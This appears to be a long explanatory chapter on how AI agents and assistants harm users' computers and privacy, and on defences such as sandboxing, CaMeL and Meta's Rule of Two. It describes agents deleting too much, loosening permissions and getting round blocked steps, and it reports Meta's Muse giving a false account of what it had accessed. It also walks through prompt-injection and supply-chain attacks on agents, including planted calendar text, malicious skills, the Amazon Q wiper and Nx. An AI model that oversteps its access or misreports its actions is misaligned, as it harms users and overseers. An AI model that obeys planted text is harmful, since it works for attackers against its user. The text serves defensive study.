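Some assistants can operate lights, heating and windows. The model generates a tool call, the maker's home service passes the command to the device, and a switch or motor moves. The device works normally throughout, so it has no fault to detect.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked assistants powered by Google's Gemini by placing text in material such as calendar invitations. When a user asked an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up, the text caused the assistant to open windows, switch on a boiler and turn off lights. They tested the attacks only on their own accounts and devices.

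Their scale of physical harm ranks switching on a boiler without being asked or darkening a room as moderate, and opening a window as severe because a burglar could climb in. That seems sensible, since the worst result of opening a window may have nothing to do with the window's hardware. A boiler's thermostat limits the water's temperature no matter who switches it on, but a motorised window has no comparable part to detect whether anybody is at home.

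The researchers informed Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement printed in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its released products. Google also said it had given all users several protections before publication, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions and better detection of planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues studied threats that included email theft as well as attacks on home devices. They initially rated 73% of these threats as high to critical, but judged that such defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

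There seems to be no documented case of criminals doing this to a real household through an AI assistant. An assistant could also open the wrong window by misunderstanding a request, and a confirmation prompt would help prevent that too.

### Limits built into the hardware

Several protections work below the operating system, where neither a model's mistake nor a careless approval can easily remove them.

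Heat is the most familiar hazard. A modern processor measures its own temperature and slows down when it gets too hot. If the temperature still reaches a fixed limit, a circuit cuts the power independently of the operating system. An agent that keeps the processor busy all night can therefore slow the computer, or make it shut down and lose unsaved work, but it should not burn out the chip. These safeguards protect the battery less well, because it ages faster in a warm machine even if the processor never reaches its limit.

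Firmware needs a different protection, because a bad version may leave the device unable to accept a good one. Many makers use a secret key to add a digital signature to each update. The device checks the signature before installing the update, so an agent cannot replace the firmware with a damaged file or its own code. This also prevents owners from installing their own firmware. Signatures don't protect against faults in a genuine update, or against harmful changes to the settings stored alongside the firmware, which other software must be able to change.

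Hardware makers can take away a control that software already had, as happened with processor voltage. Many Intel processors let programs with administrator rights adjust the voltage, which people used to keep laptops cool or make them faster. In December 2019, researchers from Birmingham, Leuven and Graz published Plundervolt, an attack that lowered the voltage until calculations in a protected part of the processor went wrong, which could reveal secrets. The attack corrupted data but did not damage the chip. Intel responded with updates that allow computer makers to lock the voltage at its normal setting, and many owners who had adjusted it harmlessly for years lost the option. The lock only blocks changes made through the processor, and software could change the voltage another way on the server boards in *PMFault*.

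### The Linux change of 2016

Linux developers faced a similar choice when ordinary deletions began to brick laptops. Their solution is a good model of a precautionary restriction because its rationale and limits are documented.

A chip on a computer's motherboard stores small pieces of data for the firmware, called variables, such as the order in which to try the disks. Linux presents these variables as files in a folder. The kernel's documentation, *efivarfs*, explains that an older interface could not handle variables larger than 1,024 bytes. In a discussion on the news site LWN, *Bricking systems using rm* (2016), the developer Matthew Garrett recalled that a folder of files had seemed the cleaner replacement, and that nobody then had reason to think firmware would be so fragile.

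A command to delete everything on the disk would also delete the "files" in this folder. An administrator might run such a command before reinstalling the system, expecting to lose only files. But deleting these erased data from the motherboard, which neither a new disk nor a fresh installation could restore. The Next Web (2016) reported on 1 February that some MSI laptops would no longer even power on afterwards, and described their firmware as missing entirely. In *efi*, the note attached to the Linux change, the programmer Peter Jones explained more precisely that some firmware had used the variables to store data that it needed for its start-up test and could not recreate.

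Jones called these faults "100% bugs" in the firmware that needed fixing. But each manufacturer would have had to fix its own firmware, and until then one careless command could ruin any affected laptop. Making the whole folder read-only would have been safe, but some programs have to delete variables in normal use. Blocking only the dangerous variables would have required knowing which ones each laptop model depended on, and Jones considered that unworkable.

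The developers therefore changed Linux to mark every firmware variable as immutable, except for a list of well-known standard ones. Even an administrator cannot change or delete a variable while it has this mark. A program that needs to delete a protected variable must first remove the mark. Kroah-Hartman (2016), in *efi*, put the change up for review for the stable 4.4 version of Linux on 1 March, a month after the press report.

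The restriction causes little inconvenience because few programs delete unusual variables, and those that do need only one extra step. If an agent's clean-up command targeted these variables by mistake, as other agents' commands have emptied home folders and drives, the system would refuse to delete them, just as it would for a person. An agent without administrator rights normally could not delete them even without the restriction.

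According to the documentation, the mark does not prevent deliberate removal, since a single standard command takes it off. It was designed to prevent accidents, and a person is unlikely to type that extra command by accident, but an agent might run it. When a deletion fails, the harness returns the error to the model, which may treat it as an obstacle and generate the command that removes the mark, much as the agent at PocketOS got past a login problem with a key from an unrelated file. No such case involving firmware variables appears to be on record. But a limit that relies on an extra step gives less protection against a program that looks for ways to finish its task, unless only the user has permission to take that step.

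## How AI programs weaken a user's security without an attacker

An agent may remove a security setting that blocks its task, just as it might remove the flag that protects a firmware variable. The user is less likely to notice this than an emptied folder, because the error message is gone and she has what she asked for. She may find out that the setting is missing only when someone exploits the gap, perhaps months later.

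Suppose a program cannot connect to a web service because the certificate that proves the service's identity has expired. An agent can get the connection working by making the program skip the certificate check, but the program will then accept an impostor too. An agent can also leak a password while investigating a failed login. It may print all the settings a program started with, including the password, and the output ends up in a log file. Logs usually have weaker protection than password files, and people attach them to bug reports.

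An agent can also leave a service open. If a user wants to see a draft web page on her phone, the agent has to make the test server on her laptop reachable from other devices. Unless somebody stops the server afterwards, other devices may still be able to reach it when she joins a café's wireless network.

### A folder opened to everyone

On Linux and macOS, every file and folder has three sets of permissions: one for its owner, one for a group of accounts and one for everyone else. Each set is written as a digit, which is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for changing, and 1 for running a file or entering a folder. So 6 allows reading and changing, and 7 allows all three.

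| Number | Owner | Group | Everyone else | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Read, change | Nothing | Nothing | A file containing a password |
| 644 | Read, change | Read | Read | A web page |
| 755 | Read, change, enter | Read, enter | Read, enter | A folder of web pages |
| 777 | Everything | Everything | Everything | Rarely appropriate |

Suppose Ana keeps a family album in a folder that only her account can open, with the number 700. A web server on the same computer is supposed to show the album to relatives, but it runs under its own account and reports "permission denied". Ana asks an agent to repair the page, and it runs this command:

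`chmod -R 777 /srv/album`

The command `chmod` sets the number, and `-R` applies it to everything inside the folder. The album now loads, but the folder also holds a settings file that contains Ana's email password. That file's number used to be 600. Now every account on the computer can read it, including the web server's, so the server may send the file to any visitor who guesses the file's name.

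Even on a computer with one user, "everyone else" includes many background services, which have their own accounts. A stranger who exploits a flaw in one of these services gains its permissions, which now include changing Ana's files.

A careful repair would set the folder to 755 and the pages to 644, and leave the settings file alone. That requires working out which files the server needs, whereas 777 works on the first try without that step. Undoing the change is harder than making it because `chmod` doesn't record the old permissions. If somebody has already copied the password, Ana also has to change it.

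### Harm from ordinary requests

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for failures of this kind in computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by processing screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. They started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard collection of desktop jobs. They changed only the wording of the user's request and planted no hostile text.

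For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and a slightly reworded request that might lead to it. The rewording could leave out a detail, such as which files to delete, or give the agent more freedom. Three other models then scored each request, which had to sound like one from a real user, keep the original goal, allow a safe interpretation and avoid mentioning the harm. This produced 361 starting requests.

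An agent then carried out each request on a virtual machine. One model summarised the agent's actions, and another judged whether they had caused harm. If they had not, a model used the record of the attempt to reword the request, and the agent tried again, up to ten times.

In one task, an agent had to create an account with limited access through SSH, a service for logging in from another computer. After a small change to the task's wording, the agent enabled password logins for the whole system. Passwords are easier to guess than the cryptographic keys SSH can require instead, so this made the computer easier to break into. Another agent had to email students who owed tuition and include "supporting finance documents". It attached a record showing every student's payment status.

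The table gives the share of requests that led to harm at some point in the search, according to the automatic judge. GPT-5 did the rewording.

| Agent | System tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

Most of the harm was low or medium in severity, which on the study's scale means it was reversible. The judge rated it high or critical for about 10% of Haiku's requests and 15% of Opus's. For Haiku and Operator, but not for Opus, the researchers removed tasks that had caused harm with their original wording, so the higher figures for Opus, the more capable model, do not prove that it is less safe.

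The automatic judge also made mistakes. Three researchers reviewed 166 runs that it had marked as harmful and confirmed 79.5% of them by majority vote. They confirmed 76.8% of Haiku's runs, which would lower its 72.5% rate to roughly 56% if the same error rate held throughout. They most often rejected a run because the behaviour was not really harmful. All three agreed on only about 70% of the runs, so even people who have studied the definition sometimes disagree about what a user would have wanted.

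The researchers also gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the 30 requests from each group that had caused Haiku's most severe failures. Opus 4.6 caused harm in 80% of the system requests and 70% of the others, though people had screened these results only provisionally. Anthropic has since released newer models that the study did not cover.

Jones and colleagues used a model to group 437 successful requests from Haiku into 29 clusters and 87 from Opus into 13. Vague clean-up wording repeatedly led agents to delete too much. In one example, a user asked an agent to clean up "any untracked files" before uploading a project. Git had no saved history for the project, so it classed every file as untracked, and the agent deleted them all.

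Across the largest clusters, agents did not reliably preserve data, limit changes to the relevant part of the system, or grant the fewest permissions necessary. The SSH case is a failure to limit changes, and Ana's folder would be a failure to limit permissions. The researchers gave the model that wrote the requests a list of possible harms, which included opening file permissions and disabling an application's security features. The clusters therefore partly reflect what the researchers were looking for, and cannot be used to rank these failures by how often they happen to users.

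### What the search implies for everyday use

A user normally makes a request once, in her own words. In the study, between 69% and 86% of the successful requests had to be reworded at least once. The 72.5% figure therefore comes from a persistent search and gives little indication of how likely an agent is to cause harm in ordinary use.

Ordinary wording was sometimes enough to cause harm. The researchers ran each original task five times to find those that caused harm without any rewording, and removed eight of the 66 tasks from Haiku's results for this reason. The tasks were not a random sample, since the researchers had kept only those where harm seemed plausible, and the same fallible judge assessed them.

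The researchers also gave seven other agents 117 requests that had caused confirmed harm with Haiku or Opus, running each request three times per agent. Between 35% and 54% of the requests caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. Nobody had adapted the wording to these agents, so the problem is not limited to one model. With millions of users, someone will eventually type a similar request, but only a count of real sessions could show how often.

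The user who asked for untracked files to be removed also wanted to upload the project. Read literally, the request covered the entire project, but emptying it would have made the upload pointless. When one reading of a request defeats its purpose and cannot be undone, an agent should take the narrower reading or ask. Answering a question would have taken this user a few seconds.

### The dispute over Meta's Muse

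A program can also weaken security while working as intended, if its maker has given it wide access. The dispute is then over what the user agreed to. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), each user's agent has a private virtual machine on Meta's infrastructure, and Meta may use queries sent to its models unless the user opts out.

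Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, installed Muse on a Mac and an iPhone. On 19 September it sent him a notification suggesting a column based on his conversation with a colleague in Apple's Messages app. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes him as saying he remembered explicitly refusing access to his messages. When he asked Muse how it got information about the conversation, it answered that it had used the notifications on his screen.

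Aten then found that Muse's message feature was on and had synchronised as far as row 187,462 of his Messages database. A row number is not a count of messages, and he said he did not know how many it represented, but a few notification previews would hardly explain why the synchronisation had reached that row.

Meta denies that Muse read the messages without permission. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on 30 September that Muse can read messages only after the user grants it Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that opens nearly all of the user's data to an app, and switches on the Messages connector inside Muse. Volný's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that David Singleton, a Meta executive, conceded that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong, but not that Muse had lacked permission. Aten replied that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear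 in the list of apps that could have it. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports that Aten also says he declined to connect Messages and later found the connection enabled.

An independent test supports Meta on the first step. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own Mac app to read the Messages database. macOS blocked it without Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database through another app that had the permission, macOS showed a confirmation prompt that Aten would have noticed. If Aten is right that the permission was off, Muse must have got past macOS in a way nobody has yet demonstrated.

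The second step protects the user less because the connector is a switch in Meta's own app. Patrick Wardle, a macOS security specialist, pointed out that an app with Full Disk Access can read chats, browsing history and browser cookies. TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l’Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse* reports that Meta's press office, when asked how Muse would avoid reading messages once it had that permission, only repeated Singleton's statement. A user who grants Full Disk Access for some other purpose therefore has to rely on Meta's code to follow the switch setting.

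A forgotten permission, together with a fault that switched the connector on, would explain much of this, but not why Muse was missing from the list. Volný also considers whether the database entry was misread or there was a genuine bug, and notes that only an independent forensic examination or a repeat of the incident could settle the question. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that Apple has since announced stricter controls on Full Disk Access, but this does not establish what happened on Aten's Mac.

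Both sides accept that Muse gave a false account of its access. For a user without technical knowledge, the obvious way to check what an agent has read is to ask it, and that failed here. The system settings show more reliably what an app can reach, but they do not record what it has read.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft had faced a similar argument over Recall, a Windows 11 feature that it announced in 2024 for its new Copilot+ laptops. Recall regularly saves screenshots and extracts their text so that a user can search for things like a page she saw last month. That text can include passwords and card numbers, as Mynavi News' *Windows 11「Recall」に新たな脆弱性か 記録データを抽出可能、研究者が指摘* (2026) explains.

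The first version kept the pictures and a database of the user's activity in unencrypted files. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, anyone with access to the computer, in person or remotely, could easily copy weeks or months of sensitive data. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a tool, TotalRecall, that demonstrated the problem.

Microsoft delayed Recall's release by almost a year. It encrypted the data, kept the encryption keys in an isolated part of the system, and required the user to unlock the data with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN. It also made Recall opt-in and added a filter meant to leave out passwords and card numbers.

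In April 2026 Hagenah published a further objection. He called the database's protection "rock solid", but found that once the user unlocks Recall, it passes the decrypted data to a less protected program for display. Clubic's *Windows 11 : l'ultracontroversée Recall de nouveau épinglée par un chercheur* explains that other software running in the same Windows session could take the data from that program without administrator rights. Microsoft investigated and classified his report as "not a vulnerability". It said the access he demonstrated was consistent with the intended protections, and that a time limit on each unlocking reduced the possible harm.

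Recall may hold everything the user looked at in the weeks before malicious software got onto the computer. Mynavi News sets out a reasonable argument for Microsoft's position, that malicious software already running on the computer can take its own screenshots, but those screenshots begin only on the day of the break-in. If a user opened her medical results in March and picked up malicious software in May, it could steal the results only if something had kept a copy. Several software makers don't rely on Microsoft's protections. For instance, the messaging app Signal and the browser Brave block Recall from recording them.

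Reports differ on Microsoft's plans for Recall. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* names an alternative, Context Vault, and Simões (2026), in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada*, describes a tool in testing that drops Recall's constant monitoring. But in November the German report *Windows 11* (2026) suggested that Microsoft intends to extend Recall itself to more users after some changes.

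### The risk of access that nobody misuses

None of these reports shows that Meta used Aten's messages against him, or that criminals have copied anyone's Recall history. Wide access still makes a user less safe, because she can lose more if something else goes wrong. Wardle had earlier found a flaw in Muse's configuration that let other programs take control of the assistant, according to РБК-Україна's *Скандал з iMessage*. A malicious program that took control of Muse could use whatever access the user had given it, even if Meta never misused that access.

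An AI program can also expose people who never chose to use it. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, the user can approve each message or let ChatGPT send them automatically. The plug-in needs Full Disk Access, and the privacy company Proton warned that it also exposes people who write to a ChatGPT user but do not use ChatGPT themselves (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request requires them. This limit reduces the exposure, but it depends on the model correctly judging what a request requires, and OpenAI could change it in an update.

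Plenty of ordinary software also has Full Disk Access. Backup programs need it to work, and Heer has granted it to disk utilities and other apps to avoid constant permission requests. The permission carries more risk in an agent, because an agent's actions are not fixed in advance. It also cannot be granted in part, so a user who wants a summary of one conversation has to give the agent access to her mail, files and browsing history as well.

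## How outsiders turn an AI program against its user

An outsider can misuse an agent's access without breaking into the computer, sometimes just by placing text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a file in a downloaded project. If the model mistakes that text for an instruction from its user, the attack is called a prompt injection. In the tests by Nassi and colleagues, calendar invitations opened windows this way. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for developers, calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models.

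### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's reviews. The harness adds the web page to the text containing the maker's standing instructions and the user's request, and the model processes all of it in the same way. If one of the reviews contains an instruction addressed to AI programs, the model may follow it.

Harnesses label the parts of a model's input, and makers train models to give the user's words priority over a web page's. But a label is just more text in the same stream, and training only makes the right response more likely. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that computers separate instructions from data more firmly for ordinary programs. The operating system can mark an area of memory as data, and the processor then will not run anything stored there, but language models have no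 dependable equivalent.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a file would not work, because users ask agents to follow installation guides, deal with requests in emails and make the changes a colleague has listed in a document. The model has to infer which instructions written by other people its user would want it to follow.

### What the outsider gains

An agent that follows an outsider's text still has its user's access rights, including access to her tax return. Security researchers call such a program a "confused deputy", because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the threats that appear when a model gains tools. Planted text could make a chatbot give a false answer, but it can make an agent alter files or transfer money. OpenAI's *Agent security in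 the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may open a system but does not establish which actions anyone has authorised there.

An outsider who plants text for an AI agent to read normally cannot see the results. To steal a user's tax return, for example, the outsider has to get the agent to send it somewhere, so blocking the agent's network access can prevent the theft. It does not prevent the planted text from making the agent delete the tax return, because deleting a file from the user's computer requires no connection.

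### A destructive instruction in Amazon's Q extension

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor VS Code. In July 2025 an outsider got a destructive instruction into an official release of the extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, explains that an access token in the build system had wider permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

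According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the added code called Amazon's Q command-line tool with an instruction to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the release and published a clean version.

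404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". SC Media says the hacker also claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning. The syntax error fits that claim, but it could also have been an ordinary mistake.

The extension would have passed the instruction to the agent as if the user had typed it. This was therefore not a prompt injection in the strict sense, where an agent comes across an instruction while reading something else, and better separation of instructions from web pages would have made no difference. A narrower token would have kept the attacker out of the repository, and a limit on what Q could delete, whoever asked, would have protected users even if the code had worked.

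Amazon's products have also had true injection flaws. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an October bulletin, acknowledges reports that accessing a malicious file during a chat session could lead Q or the coding agent Kiro to run commands without the user's confirmation. In June 2026, the company disclosed a flaw that did not depend on fooling a model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that opening a malicious project folder could automatically run commands from its configuration files if the user had agreed to trust the folder.

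### Stolen secrets in the Nx attack

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript programs, with about 4.6 million downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of several Nx packages over four hours (Strumpflohner, *S1ngularity*, on the project's blog). Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, consider it one of the first documented attacks through a software supplier to abuse AI tools.

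Installing a malicious version of the Nx build tool started a script that looked for access keys, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. If the computer had the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, the script used them to search, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. The script then used the victim's own GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's name and uploaded what it had found, so other criminals could find it too.

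Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that on 28 and 29 August, what looked like a single automated process made more than 5,500 private repositories public, affecting over 400 users and organisations. The malicious script, which ran only on Linux and macOS, also tried to make the user's computer shut down whenever they opened a new terminal window.

The script already had the user's rights before it contacted any AI tool, so the tools gave the attackers no extra access. The tools saved the attackers from programming a detailed search, although an ordinary script can also find key files by name. As with Amazon Q, the agent received the instruction as if it came from the user. The Nx team has since required manual approval for every release and changed how it proves its identity to the package registry.

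### OpenClaw and its add-ons

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent by Peter Steinberger, appeared in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and can work with her files, shell, email and calendar. She writes to it through a messaging app, and it can also start scheduled jobs on its own. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow.

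Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, and online marketplaces offer more than a million of them. A skill is mainly a written description of how to reach a goal, but it may also include its own programs. A harmful skill can mislead the model through the description the model reads, or run a malicious program directly. Reading the description beforehand offers limited protection because, as Pirch and colleagues explain, a skill does not fix a sequence of actions, and the model may choose different tool calls each time.

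In February 2026 VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious skills. They are a tiny share of all skills, but the count does not measure how many people installed them, which is what matters to users. Pirch and colleagues also cite a list of more than 100 registered security flaws in OpenClaw itself, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones. As with the complaints about coding agents, this total partly reflects the project's popularity.

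### Four personal agents compared

Pirch and colleagues tested whether agents could withstand attacks by using protections borrowed from operating systems. They argue that a harness should stay secure whatever the model generates, just as an operating system has to stay secure even when a user does something foolish.

They compared OpenClaw with three similar agents. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation that runs many of its tools in a sandbox. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code to make it easier to check. NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a sealed environment.

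The researchers looked for nine protections, including sandboxing, network filtering, limited permissions and tamper-resistant logs. Only NemoClaw sandboxed the whole agent and filtered all its network traffic. None of the four agents isolated one task from another. Each put the output of every tool into the same text, so a malicious result from one tool could influence how the agent used the next.

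They then tried 16 attacks, five through a malicious skill and eleven through messages from someone the agent already accepted as a contact. Each attack started from a clean virtual machine, mostly with default settings, and a monitor in the operating system recorded whether the forbidden effect occurred. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. The table gives the number of successes with the open model Qwen3.5.

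| Target of the attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Data of other users or skills, and the agent's memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The computer and the agent's own code and settings | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
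| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and one did not apply to Nanobot, because those programs lacked the relevant features. IronClaw failed against seven of the twelve attacks that did apply to it.

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks on the computer and the agent's own code and settings succeeded against it, including one that retrieved a secret from the user's home folder. Only two of the fifteen equivalent attempts on the other agents worked. But eleven attacks succeeded against NemoClaw, which had the most complete sandbox, because many of them misused actions the agent was allowed to take. For instance, all four agents sent unsolicited messages to another person when the attacker asked.

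Some of these results matter less to a person who uses an agent alone. Three attacks targeted other people who shared the same agent, and the message attacks required the attacker to be an accepted contact.

The attacks' success also depended on the model. When the researchers ran OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked, though they had not reworded the attacks for the new model, as a determined attacker would. On IronClaw, six of the seven attacks that had worked earlier still worked with GPT-5.5. The more capable model therefore blocked many simple attacks on OpenClaw, the least protected agent, but it did not make up for missing limits in the harness.

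### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, limits what a model can affect if planted text misleads it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. A second model reads the channel but has no tools and can only return an address. Ordinary software runs the program. Planted text in the channel cannot add a step because the planning model never reads it.

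The text could still make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against rules before every tool call. One rule forbids sending a message to an address from an untrusted source. This rule would also block the legitimate message to Bob, whose address came from the same channel, so the user would have to confirm the address or supply it herself.

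CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, while only slightly reducing the amount of work completed, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But it checks its rules only as the plan runs, so a forbidden last step can waste all the work before it. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before the first action and has the planner repair it if necessary. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

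The separation is harder to apply to agents that operate a desktop, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every step before any model looked at the screen, with branches for what might appear. While the plan runs, a second model checks the screen for conditions such as an open login page, and ordinary software picks the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in AgentDojo.

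The separation greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. Of 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without it, the protected system completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when given five attempts at each. The paper emphasises the second figure, but a user would get that result only if somebody could tell which attempt succeeded. A failed attempt might also damage the user's real files before the next one starts. The protected system used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text by which makers usually charge. Its success depended mostly on the planning model, so newer models may narrow the gap.

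An attacker can still influence which branch of its plan the agent takes. A plan for browsing the web will usually include closing any cookie notice. In one test, the agent clicked on an advertisement that imitated such a notice and opened the attacker's website, although every step was in the plan. Neither comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code nor asking an independent model for a second opinion reliably stopped the attacks. CaMeL's rules are difficult to apply here because the same click can close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

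The separation also does not suit jobs whose steps are in the untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to do whatever her landlord's email requests, the planner cannot plan the work because it cannot read the email.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a simpler restriction. It allows an agent to do any two of three things on its own in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If the agent needs to do all three, a person must supervise it, for example by approving its actions, or the developer must provide some other reliable check.

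Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions for the assistant to collect private emails and forward them to a stranger. Removing any one of the three abilities stops the attack, but each option has a drawback.

The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but it would then ignore a first message from a new client, and a criminal who took over a friend's account could still attack it. It could work without access to the real inbox, which would be safe but nearly useless for this job. Or it could write drafts freely and wait for the user's approval before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. This keeps most of the benefit, provided the user reads the drafts.

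A coding agent on a laptop usually starts with two of the three abilities, since it can read and change the user's files. It gains the third when it opens a web page or a stranger's project, and from then on the rule requires supervision. Users who switch off approval prompts remove that supervision, which breaks the rule unless a sandbox or another control takes away one of the abilities.

An agent can change which two abilities it has partway through a job. Meta suggests that it could first research something on the internet without access to private data, then switch permanently to working on internal systems with outside communication disabled. Planted text that the agent read in the first stage could still be in the model's context, but the agent would have no way to send the private data out.

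The rule depends heavily on what a developer counts as sensitive. If the developer doesn't consider holiday photos sensitive, an agent that reads web pages and can change files in the photo folder complies with the rule, but an instruction planted in a page could still make the agent delete the photos. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

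## Training and instructing models to avoid damage

Long before language models existed, researchers worried about programs that delete the wrong files. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a "softbot", or software robot, whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting documents that exist nowhere else. The user had not told it to keep those documents, but nobody can list everything they want to keep with every request. Weld and Etzioni therefore looked for standing rules that a program could check before it acted.

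### The "dont-disturb" and "restore" rules

A `dont-disturb` rule names a condition that the agent must never make false. It outranks the user's orders, so an agent told to free disk space must refuse if it can do so only by breaking the rule. A `restore` rule is weaker because it only requires the condition to hold again once the agent has finished. For example, the agent may uncompress old mail to search it, as long as it compresses the mail again afterwards. When a `restore` rule conflicts with the user's order, the agent follows the order.

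Both rules apply relative to the state of the computer at the time of the request. If a private file is already open to everyone, a rule against exposing files does not require the agent to close it, only to avoid exposing more. An agent can therefore always obey every `dont-disturb` rule at once, if necessary by doing nothing.

For the disk job, Weld and Etzioni use this rule:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

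The letter f stands for any file, and ∨ means "or". For each file, either a copy must exist on tape or the file itself must still exist. Suppose the agent considers the command `rm paper.tex`, and there is no tape copy of that paper. The planner, the part of the program that chooses actions, compares the command's effect with the rule and finds a conflict. It then has four possible responses:

- **Disavow.** The planner can ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. That does not apply here, because `paper.tex` still exists.
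- **Confront.** Some actions do damage only under certain conditions, which the agent can prevent. `rm` deletes the file regardless.
- **Evade.** The agent can copy the paper to tape first, so that deleting it no longer breaks the rule.
- **Refuse.** The planner can drop the command and look for another way to free space.

The agent must therefore archive the paper or leave it alone. The check is quick, and it guarantees that no plan breaks the rule, provided that the agent has complete and correct information about the computer, nothing else changes the computer, and every action has fully predictable effects. These are strict assumptions, and Weld and Etzioni listed relaxing them as an open question.

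Agents on real computers do not meet these conditions. In the junction deletion of September 2026, a planner with this rule would have approved the clean-up script if its model of the disk had treated the junctions as ordinary folders of test copies. Somebody also has to write the rules in terms a program can easily check, such as whether a file has a copy on tape, rather than whether it matters to the user.

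### A penalty for closing off other goals

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tried to prevent damage without listing what to protect. They reasoned that damage usually interferes with many goals at once, as a broken vase spoils every plan that involves it. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, even goals chosen at random.

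The method belongs to reinforcement learning, where a reward function sets the score for each action. Turner and colleagues replace the ordinary reward with this one:

`R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)`

`Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|`

`Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)`

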